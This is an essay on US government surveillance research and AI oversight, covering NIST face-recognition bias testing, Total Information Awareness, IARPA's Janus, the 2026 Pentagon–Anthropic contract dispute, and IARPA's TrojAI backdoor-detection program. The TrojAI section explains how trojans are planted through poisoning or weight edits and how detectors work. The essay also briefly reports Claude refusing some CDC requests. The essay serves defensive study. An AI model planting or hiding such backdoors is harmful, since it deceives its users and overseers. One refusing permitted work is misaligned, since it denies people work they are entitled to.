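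The case against the defense agencies is stronger for covert photography, because the Navy was funding Boult's work when he set up the camera. But the Navy wanted software that could handle blur at long range, and it may not have cared whether the people in the pictures knew they were being photographed.

IARPA writes the rules of its own programs, so following other people's practice is a weak excuse. While Janus was collecting faces from the web, IARPA's Babel program was recording telephone calls only by people who had signed consent forms. The most likely explanation is that the web had plenty of faces but very few labeled telephone calls in Igbo, so IARPA had to make those recordings itself. Federal rules on human research encourage the same distinction, because they generally require consent from people whom researchers recruit but are much more lenient about material that is already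 public.

IARPA could have made consent a condition of Janus funding. This would have protected several thousand people and shown academics that they could build a varied dataset without scraping. It probably would not have reversed the trend, because companies had their own pictures and did not need IARPA's money.

### NIST's study of demographic differences

A government agency did, however, set the standard for public reporting of errors. The most important example is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which measured how the accuracy of face recognition varied with age, sex, and race or country of birth. The study tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, most of them companies, on 18.27 million pictures of 8.49 million people. The pictures came from arrests, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings.

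The central design decision was to give each algorithm one threshold for everybody, as nearly all real systems do. Many academic studies instead adjust the threshold so that every group has the same false match rate, then compare how often the system misses a match. That procedure hides differences in false match rates, which turned out to be the largest differences.

Grother and colleagues found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly. In American arrest photographs, American Indians had the highest false match rates. False non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less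 than three. Black people had the lowest false non-match rates in arrest photographs, but people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates in the lower-quality photographs from border crossings.

A hundredfold difference in false match rates can matter a lot even when both rates look small. Suppose that, at the same threshold, the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for pairs of people from one group and 1 in 1,000 for pairs from another. A person from each group walks past a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,000 people, all from their own group. If the comparisons are independent, the first person has about a 1% chance of a false match and the second has about a 63% chance.

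The differences were not inevitable. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data matter. In one-to-many searches, a few developers' algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches. But *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports higher false positive rates for African American women when NIST searched an FBI database of 1.6 million arrest photographs. A false positive in such a search could lead to a false accusation.

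NIST did not try to explain the differences, and it used no pictures from the web or surveillance video.

### How Gender Shades differs

People often cite NIST's study together with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The audit tested whether commercial software correctly classified the gender of members of parliament in photographs sorted by skin type. Raji and Fried report that the software performed up to 30% worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

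Gender classification is a different task from face recognition. A gender classifier assigns one picture to a category its developers chose, whereas a recognition system compares two pictures. A product that does both can make errors in one task without making them in the other. For example, it can classify two women correctly but mistake one for the other. Grother and colleagues complain that people had widely used *Gender Shades* and a similar study to condemn face recognition, which neither had tested. They are right that the studies tested a different task, but their own results showed that recognition had serious demographic differences too.

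*Gender Shades* nevertheless influenced NIST, which names the gender studies among its reasons for doing the 2019 work. NIST already knew about the subject, since the vendor test had shown differences by sex and age in 2002, and the agency had regularly published demographic results for one-to-one matching since 2017. The outside audit probably turned a technical matter into one the agency had to address at length.

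### What NIST publishes and who uses it

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now includes a table, which NIST last updated in March 2025, of results for each one-to-one algorithm. It divides people into 50 groups by five regions, five age bands and two sexes, and compares only people within the same group. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then lists the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them. A second table covers false non-matches. A buyer can therefore see when two algorithms with similar overall accuracy have very different gaps in error rates between groups.

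Vendors use these figures selectively. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, stressed that false match rates were below 1% despite the differences, but a rate only slightly below 1% would still be far too high for searching a large gallery. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the association tells policymakers that government programs already use some of the best products and that NIST identified six suppliers with "undetectable" differences in false positives. The claim about the six suppliers is accurate, but they are a small minority of the 99 developers.

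Lawmakers have made the tests part of procurement. A 2022 Virginia law on police use requires software to have scored at least 98% true positives in a NIST test, with "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The accuracy requirement doesn't cover false matches, and the law doesn't define "minimal." NIST had noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a difference was tolerable.

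A defendant can use NIST's results only if the defense knows which algorithm the police used. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the face recognition system used in the case so that the defense could challenge its reliability.

### Accountability and legitimacy

The best argument for NIST's testing is that vendors cannot choose a flattering threshold afterwards, as companies can without it. Raji and Fried write that when researchers reported that Amazon's software performed poorly on some groups, the company recalculated its accuracy at a higher threshold, although its police customers were using the much lower default. Publishing NIST's results may also have encouraged improvements. The French company Idemia, one of the vendors with no detectable difference in false positives, publicly explained how it had achieved this.

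NIST had been giving developers demographic results since 2017 to encourage them to fix the problem, but in 2019 it said only that this "may have happened in some cases". Developers' main incentive was still to miss fewer matches overall. Companies also enter voluntarily, submit prototypes that may differ from what they sell, and face no penalty from NIST for a bad result. The later tables make it easy to compare companies' demographic differences, which strengthens the incentive to reduce them, but only if buyers look at the tables.

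Some critics think the testing does harm by making the technology respectable. Raji and Fried, who want better evaluation, also argue that governments developed face recognition to find and arrest suspects, and that this purpose shaped the tests. A high score can shift the debate from whether the police should scan a crowd to whether the software is accurate enough. The National Institute of Justice describes vendors as seeking "national validation" from NIST, and praises a cycle in which agencies fund the research, NIST identifies the best algorithms and agencies then use them. NIST states in its reports that naming a product does not mean endorsing it, but vendors are still likely to use the results to sell their products.

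NIST's defenders can answer that companies were already selling face recognition, and that the testing gave critics some of their strongest evidence. Without the 2019 study, the public would have had to rely on much smaller studies and the vendors' own claims. This is a good answer to people who object to unequal errors, but not to those who object to the surveillance itself, because recognizing everyone equally well may make surveillance more effective.

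The accountability argument is stronger overall, but it covers only what NIST measures. In many police investigations, the software applies no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for every search. Grother and colleagues point out that differences in the algorithm's false positives then don't matter, because every search returns wrong candidates. The error that matters is the reviewer picking an innocent person from the candidates, and NIST's study did not test for that.

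## Dual use and the oversight of surveillance research

NIST can measure how often a face recognition system is wrong, but it doesn't decide who uses the system or whom they look for. Congress, judges, ethics boards and agency officials make those decisions, and each can intervene only at certain points between a research proposal and a working tool. How much each can do depends largely on when surveillance became a purpose of the research.

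### Dual use, surveillance by design and repurposing

Research is dual use when it serves both a beneficial or civilian purpose and a harmful or military one. An example is DARPA's EARS program, which developed software to turn speech into text. The same recognizer can caption a news broadcast for deaf viewers or transcribe an intercepted telephone call without modification.

IARPA's DIVA program, which developed software to detect activities in security camera video, was surveillance research from the start. A hospital might also use the software, but that would be a by-product.

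Repurposing means putting work done for another reason to surveillance or military use. University researchers built image-recognition networks to label everyday photographs. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which adapted such networks to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. After thousands of its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, but other contractors continued the work.

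Each of these calls for a different kind of control. A funder can refuse to pay for a surveillance program, but refusing to fund speech recognition would also deprive deaf viewers of captions. No review board can assess a use that nobody has thought of, so officials can do little about repurposing except regulate the use itself. Large programs often combine these cases, which makes them harder to stop cleanly.

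### What Total Information Awareness proposed

In its report to Congress, DARPA (2003) dates the Total Information Awareness program to the aftermath of the September 11, 2001, attacks. The agency set up an Information Awareness Office to run it, under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. A jury had convicted Poindexter over the Iran-Contra affair, but an appeals court had overturned the convictions.

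The idea was that people planning an attack have to travel, rent rooms, buy materials and talk to one another, and that each activity leaves a record. Any one record looks innocent, but a system that searched many databases together might recognize the combination before the attack. According to IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA*, the program would have mined credit card, medical, travel and police data.

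DARPA funded the parts of Total Information Awareness separately, and those parts had other uses. Some teams, including those in TIDES and EARS, worked on extracting facts from foreign speech and text. Others looked for links between people and events, or wrote software that let analysts in different agencies work on the same theory. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts fiscal 2003 spending at $137.5 million for these research programs and only $10 million for combining them into the prototype that alarmed people.

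Many computer scientists doubted that the prototype could work. If there were 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people and the system classified 99.9% of both groups correctly, it would flag 999 terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in 300 would be a terrorist. Real accuracy would probably have been much lower, because there had been too few attacks to learn a reliable pattern from.

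DARPA responded to privacy concerns partly by funding research on a "privacy appliance", a device between the analyst and the databases that would hide names until the analyst had authority to see them and would log every search. Its experiments used data about imaginary people, along with data that intelligence agencies already held lawfully. But DARPA did not formally assess the program's effect on privacy before starting it.

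### How Congress ended it

Most of the public first heard of the program from newspapers in November 2002. Early the next year, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon had a provision added to a spending law that would stop the program's funding unless the Defense Secretary, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence sent Congress a detailed report by May 20, 2003. The law also barred agencies from deploying the system or its parts without specific authorization from Congress, except in lawful military operations abroad and lawful foreign intelligence work that was wholly overseas or aimed wholly at non-Americans. DARPA delivered the report on time and changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness.

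In July, Congress also considered a House bill that would have kept restrictions on deployment without ending the research. Its text appears in beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment*. Later that month, senators revealed that Poindexter's office was paying for a website where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. The Pentagon canceled the site within a day, and Poindexter soon resigned. Wyden said the discovery gave him another reason to keep pressing, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003).

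In September, House and Senate negotiators cut off the program's money and ordered DARPA to close the whole office immediately, as Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reports. A few days later, some of the researchers told a Pentagon advisory committee that the program had died largely because DARPA explained its uses and safeguards badly. Nextgov's *Researchers still defending terror program* (2003) and the office's logo, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid looking at the globe, suggest they may have been partly right. But better publicity would not have answered the main objection, that the finished system needed the records of people nobody suspected of anything.

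### What the law still allowed

The ban had a large exception. Section 8131 of the spending law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), prohibited any spending on the program but exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence", which were described in a classified annex.

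The law, as reprinted by beSpacific, also allowed agencies to deploy these tools only in lawful military operations outside the United States, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted "wholly overseas, or wholly against non-United States citizens". The second part of that phrase would cover a foreigner living in Chicago. Because the restriction applied to deployment, the agencies could continue to develop the tools.

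DARPA moved the program's research on speech and translation to another of its offices, but the research on the privacy appliance ended. ARDA, the intelligence agencies' research office at the NSA, took over the two contracts that PR Watch traced. The $19 million contract was for the prototype, which ARDA called Basketball. The other was for Genoa II, the software for sharing theories between analysts, which became Topsail. ARDA was already running a comparable program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, which Congress left in place.

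In 2004 the Defense Department said it had not shared the program's data-mining technology (The Washington Times, 2004). This is hard to reconcile with the contracts, unless officials considered a transfer to ARDA internal because the NSA is part of the department. Some of the record is still secret, so the National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) calls its account of the program accurate "but possibly incomplete."

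The exception is in the law, so the negotiators evidently meant some of the work to survive, and the agencies do not seem to have evaded Congress by continuing it. The negotiators replaced a public program with secret ones, under limits on use much like those Congress had set earlier that year. Americans therefore gained little new legal protection from the change, and outsiders had much less to examine than when DARPA was publishing its plans.

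### What the Janus records show

Janus, IARPA's face recognition program, attracted much less attention while it was running. Much of what the public knows about its practical side comes from a lawsuit. In January 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration for records on recognizing people by face, voice or gait. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2019) covers agreements between agencies, accuracy requirements, and the number of searches and arrests. The ACLU sued later that year and received thousands of pages, which the *Washington Post* described in March 2023.

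The *Post*, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that FBI scientists worked with the program's leaders and academic experts to design and test the software. They wanted it to handle "truly unconstrained face imagery" from cameras in places such as subway stations and street corners. In a 2019 presentation, an IARPA program manager spoke of "scaling to support millions of subjects" and of quickly identifying partly hidden faces.

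Gizmodo's *The FBI Tested Facial Recognition Software on Americans for Years* adds that researchers hoped to detect people from up to 1,000 meters away and collected pictures from a small fixed-wing drone above a marketplace. The marketplace was probably part of a Defense Department training site where Janus researchers filmed volunteers for a surveillance-video dataset that they published in 2018, although the headline suggests that the FBI was trying the software on passersby.

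Janus ended in 2020, and its work went into Horus, a web-based face search tool. The Daily BS (2023), summarizing the *Post*, reports that the government provided the technology to at least six federal agencies and to a Pentagon office that supports civilian police forces. Gizmodo identifies the office as the Combating Terrorism Technical Support Office. Biometric Update's *US allegedly developing domestic biometric surveillance; opposition mounts* describes Horus as the FBI's tool. The reports agree that the work reached operational agencies but differ on who owned Horus.

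The critics go further in predicting what agencies could do with the technology. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told Gizmodo that it could enable "pervasive tracking of anyone or everyone", and Albert Fox Cahn, who runs an anti-surveillance group, said that agencies could follow people across whole cities with a few cameras. The press accounts do not describe anyone connecting Horus to live street cameras, or any search or arrest that relied on it. Even the *Post*, in the opening paragraphs reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, says only that the techniques "could help" to identify or track Americans without their knowledge.

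The predictions are reasonable, though, because the FBI's part in Janus began well before Horus. The FBI is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, so domestic use was at least possible while the researchers were still designing the tests. Erik Learned-Miller, a University of Massachusetts researcher who worked on Janus and had earlier helped create Labeled Faces in the Wild, said officials tried to distinguish what they would do at home from what they would do abroad. But he also remembered wondering, "What does the intelligence community really want to do with this stuff?"

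### Controls by stage

Officials had several chances to stop or limit both programs. The table shows who makes the decision at each stage and what happened.

| Stage and control | Who decides | What it can stop | Total Information Awareness | Janus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before funding: questions about misuse and leaks | IARPA's managers and director | Research that an enemy could copy and use | No effect, as IARPA did not exist | No known effect |
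| Before funding: privacy and civil liberties review | Agency lawyers, privacy officers and directors | A program, or its use of real personal data | No known effect | No known effect |
| During research: human-subject rules | Ethics boards and the sponsor | Experiments that mistreat participants | No known effect | Did not stop the use of web photographs without consent |
| During research: research security | The sponsor and the laboratory | Theft, and access by foreign governments | No known effect | No known effect |
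| Publication or export | The sponsor, and the Commerce and State Departments | Release of results, or sales abroad | Did not stop the work, but secrecy hid its successors | Did not stop publication of the benchmarks |
| Use: statute | Congress | Spending, or particular uses | Ended DARPA's program and restricted the tools that survived | No specific limit |
| Use: warrants | Judges | Particular searches | Ended before any domestic use | No known effect |
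| Use: agency policy | Agency heads | Uses that the law permits | No known effect | No known effect |

IARPA's questions about misuse and leaks are associated with Jason Matheny, its director from 2015 to 2018. Before funding a program, the agency would ask how long a rival country or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it. It would also ask whether the United States would regret developing the technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, how foreign intelligence services might misread the program, and whether defenses could be developed first.

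These are good questions for a tool that helps to design viruses, and much better than DARPA's traditional list, which has none about harm. They work less well for surveillance because they mainly cover misuse by outsiders after a leak, whereas the ACLU worries about what the FBI might do with software it received legitimately. Matheny also became director a year after Janus began. If someone had asked the questions in 2014, the answer would probably have been that rivals could soon build similar systems anyway, which is an argument for going ahead.

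A civil liberties officer on the staff of the Director of National Intelligence can raise civil liberties concerns about surveillance research. Congress created both positions in a 2004 law. But the officer advises the Director and has no independent veto, so the people who want the research also decide whether it goes ahead.

Ethics boards are more independent but have a narrower job. Under federal rules, they are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers. A board can therefore require consent from volunteers filmed for a study, but should not weigh who might be watched with the resulting technology ten years later. The rules also barely applied to Total Information Awareness, because research on fictional people does not require consent. A 2017 revision excludes authorized intelligence and defense operations from the definition of research.

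Research security and export controls mostly protect the sponsor's advantage over other countries. A security review might keep a foreign government's employee off a team, for example. Neither control restricts unclassified work much, since a 1985 presidential directive says basic research should normally stay free of restrictions, and export rules largely exempt published results. In 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to several Chinese companies, including the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The restrictions made it harder for the companies to buy American chips, but the companies could still use methods published in conference papers.

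Warrants restrict the use of surveillance tools by requiring a judge to find good reason for a particular search. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history. Fox Cahn argues that tracking people by their faces is unconstitutional for the same reason, but the court has not ruled on that question. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. At least 16 cities and towns had restricted face recognition by 2023, according to Gizmodo, but local rules do not bind federal agencies.

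A statute was the only control that clearly stopped anything in either case, and it depended on publicity. DARPA described Total Information Awareness on its own website, under an alarming name, so Congress could act before the system was finished. The ACLU's records on Janus, however, came out three years after the program had ended and its software had been transferred elsewhere.

### When an agency buys a finished model

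Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, skips most of these stages. A company trains the model with its own money for customers of every kind, and a defense or intelligence agency buys access afterwards. No program manager has to justify the research, and no agency privacy officer sees a proposal. Testing before release can detect some dangerous abilities, but most customers want the model to be able to read a pile of documents and summarize what they reveal about someone.

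A model with access to purchased location data, social media posts and travel records can assemble an account of a person's life without any new research program. This capability is close to what Poindexter's office was trying to build. The 2003 ban covered Total Information Awareness, its successors and the parts that DARPA had developed, and an ordinary commercial model is none of these. In a brief supporting the AI company Anthropic, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) argue that existing law does not adequately protect people when agencies apply AI to the enormous collections of data they already hold.

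The purchase creates one new control, the contract, because a company can refuse to sell unless the customer accepts limits stricter than the law. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether a company should impose such limits.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes how the dispute began in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill. With those limits in place, the Defense Department gave the company a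 Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the department would either use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits or declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

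Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

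The department argues that vendors should not control military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. His under secretary, Emil Michael, said that in one negotiation Anthropic's leaders expected officers to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and he warned that the company might disable or alter the model during a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, said in the institute's statement that a company may decline the government's business but can't become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

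Anthropic replied that the two limits reflected what it knew about its own model. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and it feared that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier. On the question of sabotage, the company gave evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Before the ban, Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation Michael mentioned.

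### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the ban that month, and the government appealed, according to Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the law she was applying covers sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not. She also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential just before calling it a danger, and that Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" to Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation.

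Lin's ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. MeriTalk notes that the department can still change suppliers by lawful means.

On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

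The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement. The 2018 act refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", not by an adversary. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would.

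Katsas's worry that a model might refuse to work has some basis, even without a secret switch. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. A refusal like that would be much more serious in combat. But the military version has different safeguards, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Lin also notes that the government conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department therefore has a good reason to test Claude carefully or buy something else, but a weak reason to tell contractors to cut all ties with its maker.

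The department is right that a company is poorly placed to decide what the military may do. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and another executive might refuse to support a use that most of the public wants. But allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to statutes, warrants and agency policy, which have large gaps. Buying Americans' location data is often lawful, for example. Limits on autonomous weapons also depend heavily on policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a Secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

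Anthropic's limits alone would not have closed these gaps. The company could not enforce them technically or see what the military was asking Claude to do, so it relied on the department to honor them. A written term would still have given inspectors and whistleblowers something to cite, but it would have applied to only one of the Pentagon's suppliers. Congress could put the same two limits into law for every supplier, which would answer the department's objection to a private veto. The 2003 law on Total Information Awareness is a precedent for restricting how agencies use a technology domestically while letting them develop it, though its classified annex is a poor model because it makes compliance harder to check.

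## Public funding as a means of steering frontier AI

A contract or a law can limit what an agency does with a model that a company has already built, while research funding can influence the model before it is finished. If the funding pays for a better safeguard and the company adopts it, every customer gets it, including those with no power to negotiate.

Steering means changing what companies build or how safely they build it, while speeding up means getting the same thing sooner. A grant steers a company if it leads the company to check its models for hidden sabotage when it otherwise wouldn't have, but not if it only gives the company a better coding assistant in March instead of September. The distinction is less clear for safety research, because a safeguard that arrives a year earlier may be in time to prevent an accident.

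### Buyers, data and the cost of experiments

The programs that most clearly changed what researchers worked on had three advantages: few other buyers wanted the result, the sponsor could supply data that nobody else had, and a university group could afford the experiments. IARPA's Babel program had all three. It funded research on searching speech in languages for which this technology had few paying customers.

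DARPA's recent AI programs are small compared with Alphabet's capital spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending for 2025, most of it on servers and data centers, and in February 2026 it forecast roughly twice as much for that year. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) capped the first projects in their new AI Forge program at $1.5 million each, which equals about nine minutes of Alphabet's 2025 spending. All the prizes in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA put at more than $29 million, equal less than three hours of it.

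The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies. Alphabet's servers also run YouTube and its cloud business, and an agency that wants to influence safety research only has to spend a noticeable amount compared with what companies spend on the same problem, which they don't publish. A few million dollars could matter a great deal if companies employ five people on the problem, but hardly at all if they employ 500.

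Companies now collect or buy enormous quantities of text to train their models, so data are no longer scarce in the way they were for Babel. But some useful material still has no commercial supplier. For example, nobody sells large sets of deliberately sabotaged models with a record of how each was sabotaged.

No university can afford to train a frontier model, but testing one can be cheap. Researchers can also study the internal workings of any model whose weights (the numbers it learns in training) are free to download, but they depend on companies to release those weights. IARPA's program on sabotaged models could not start work on large language models until Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023.

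Public funding is therefore very unlikely to determine how capable frontier models become. It is more likely to help with problems that companies neglect and that outsiders can study on finished models.

### TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI program looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model. A model with a trojan works normally until its input contains a particular trigger. In 2017 researchers demonstrated this with a traffic-sign network that did well on ordinary test pictures but misread a stop sign that carried a small visual mark. An attacker can plant a trojan by adding poisoned examples to the training data or by altering the weights directly. Trojans are a risk for anyone who downloads a model that somebody else trained, as most organizations now do.

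According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. (IARPA's website gives 2015, which would put the program two years before the traffic-sign demonstration.) The report, written by Reese, the program manager, and members of the test and research teams, explains that IARPA chose to inspect finished models because buyers rarely see the training data.

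TrojAI used the common task evaluation that DARPA had developed for speech. In each round, NIST and its partners prepared clean and sabotaged models, and teams submitted detectors to tell them apart. The testers withheld the final test models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard, which groups outside the program could also enter. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later ones covered question answering, object detection, game-playing agents and software that looks for malicious PDF files. The program added large language models in April 2024, and two more rounds that year tested ways of repairing a sabotaged model.

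Two kinds of detector emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector has similar models for comparison, but in a large model the traces of a trojan become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches backward for an input that sets off suspicious behavior. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work.

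The evaluators also tested a simpler technique on some of the language models, called a linear probe. As a model reads a text, it represents what it has read as a long list of numbers. The evaluators averaged these lists over inputs that had set off the trojan and over inputs that had not, and then scored any other input x with:

Score = (average when active − average when inactive) · x

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) when the trojan is active and (1, 2) when it is not. The difference is (2, −1). An input of (3, 2) scores 4 and one of (1, 1) scores 1, so the first looks more like a triggered input.

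For each trojan, the evaluators used the best probe from any layer of the model. On average, it scored a triggered input higher than an ordinary one about 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 99.8% when the attacker had trained the model to produce its planted response immediately after the trigger, but 86.5% when the response could come anywhere later in the text. The evaluators already knew each trigger and used it to build the probe. To use this method on a suspicious model, a buyer would first have to find the trigger, which is the hard part.

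Even a successful search may recover a trigger that people cannot interpret. In a 2024 competition, evaluators used image-generating software to make recovered triggers more recognizable, and about 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognized a clownfish 92% of the time but an apple only 3% of the time, worse than guessing. The method still had the second-best average in the competition.

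The report concludes that models often develop "natural" trojans by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can exploit these too. It also concludes that nobody knows how to remove a trojan and be sure it is gone without damaging the model. It describes large language models as a "security crisis" because they have so many possible text triggers that traditional detection methods are impractical. The tests may also have been easier than detecting trojans in the real world. A sabotaged model qualified for the main language-model round only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time, whereas an attacker with many chances might accept a much lower success rate.

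People who ran or worked in the program wrote all this, so their admissions of failure are more believable than their claims of influence. They say that TrojAI's datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but also that they had hoped for more outside participation. The program probably did bring more researchers to a subject that had barely existed in 2019, a modest kind of steering that did not depend on the detectors working. It is harder to argue that TrojAI changed frontier models, since its detectors were weakest on those models. Companies were also studying the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic planted triggers in their own language models and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove them.

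### BENGAL

IARPA's BENGAL program (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) addressed more ordinary failures of language models. An intelligence analyst who asks a model to summarize a hundred reports needs to know which report each claim came from and whether the model invented any claims. IARPA asked teams to choose a subject, describe how a model could fail in it, and develop methods to detect and reduce those failures or to work safely with a model that still had them.

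Commercial customers also complain about the language model flaws that IARPA's BENGAL program studies. A law firm needs accurate citations as much as an intelligence agency does, so companies already had a strong reason to work on these flaws. BENGAL is therefore a less likely case of public funding steering AI than TrojAI. If language models now invent fewer sources, IARPA's money is unlikely to be the main reason.

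### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, in collaboration with the health agency ARPA-H. The goal was to develop software that could find and repair security flaws in open-source programs. Hospitals, banks and water systems rely on this freely shared code. Volunteers maintain much of it and have little money for security.

The rules resembled those of DARPA's desert races for driverless cars. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that teams had to build systems that ran without any human intervention. A system earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and patching it correctly, with extra credit for speed and accuracy. The organizers used real programs and planted most of the flaws themselves, so they knew in advance what most of the flaws were.

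DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports the results of the competition's final. Seven systems searched 54 million lines of code for 63 planted flaws. Together they found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A flaw counted if any one system found it. (DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 is 68% of all 63 and about 80% of the 54.) Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million.

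The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is better evidence of their usefulness. Twelve were in Java programs and six were in programs written in C, an older language that much basic software depends on. The teams supplied 11 patches. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists all 11 under Java, although the systems had handled planted flaws in the two languages about equally well.

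DARPA's best-known figure from the final is a cost of about $152 per task. According to the presentation, a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, so $152 is not the price of fixing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing in the final, including $82,000 on 1.9 million queries to language models. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws they patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. This overstates the computing cost for a single system, because the seven systems were often looking for the same flaws, but it also leaves out two years of engineering. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws offer from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, so automated repair looks like good value even at $8,300 per flaw.

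Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied the language models. Each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, divided equally among the teams, so a university could take part without training its own model. Team Atlanta, the winner, stressed reliability as much as new ideas, writing that a long contest in real time demanded "extreme engineering reliability".

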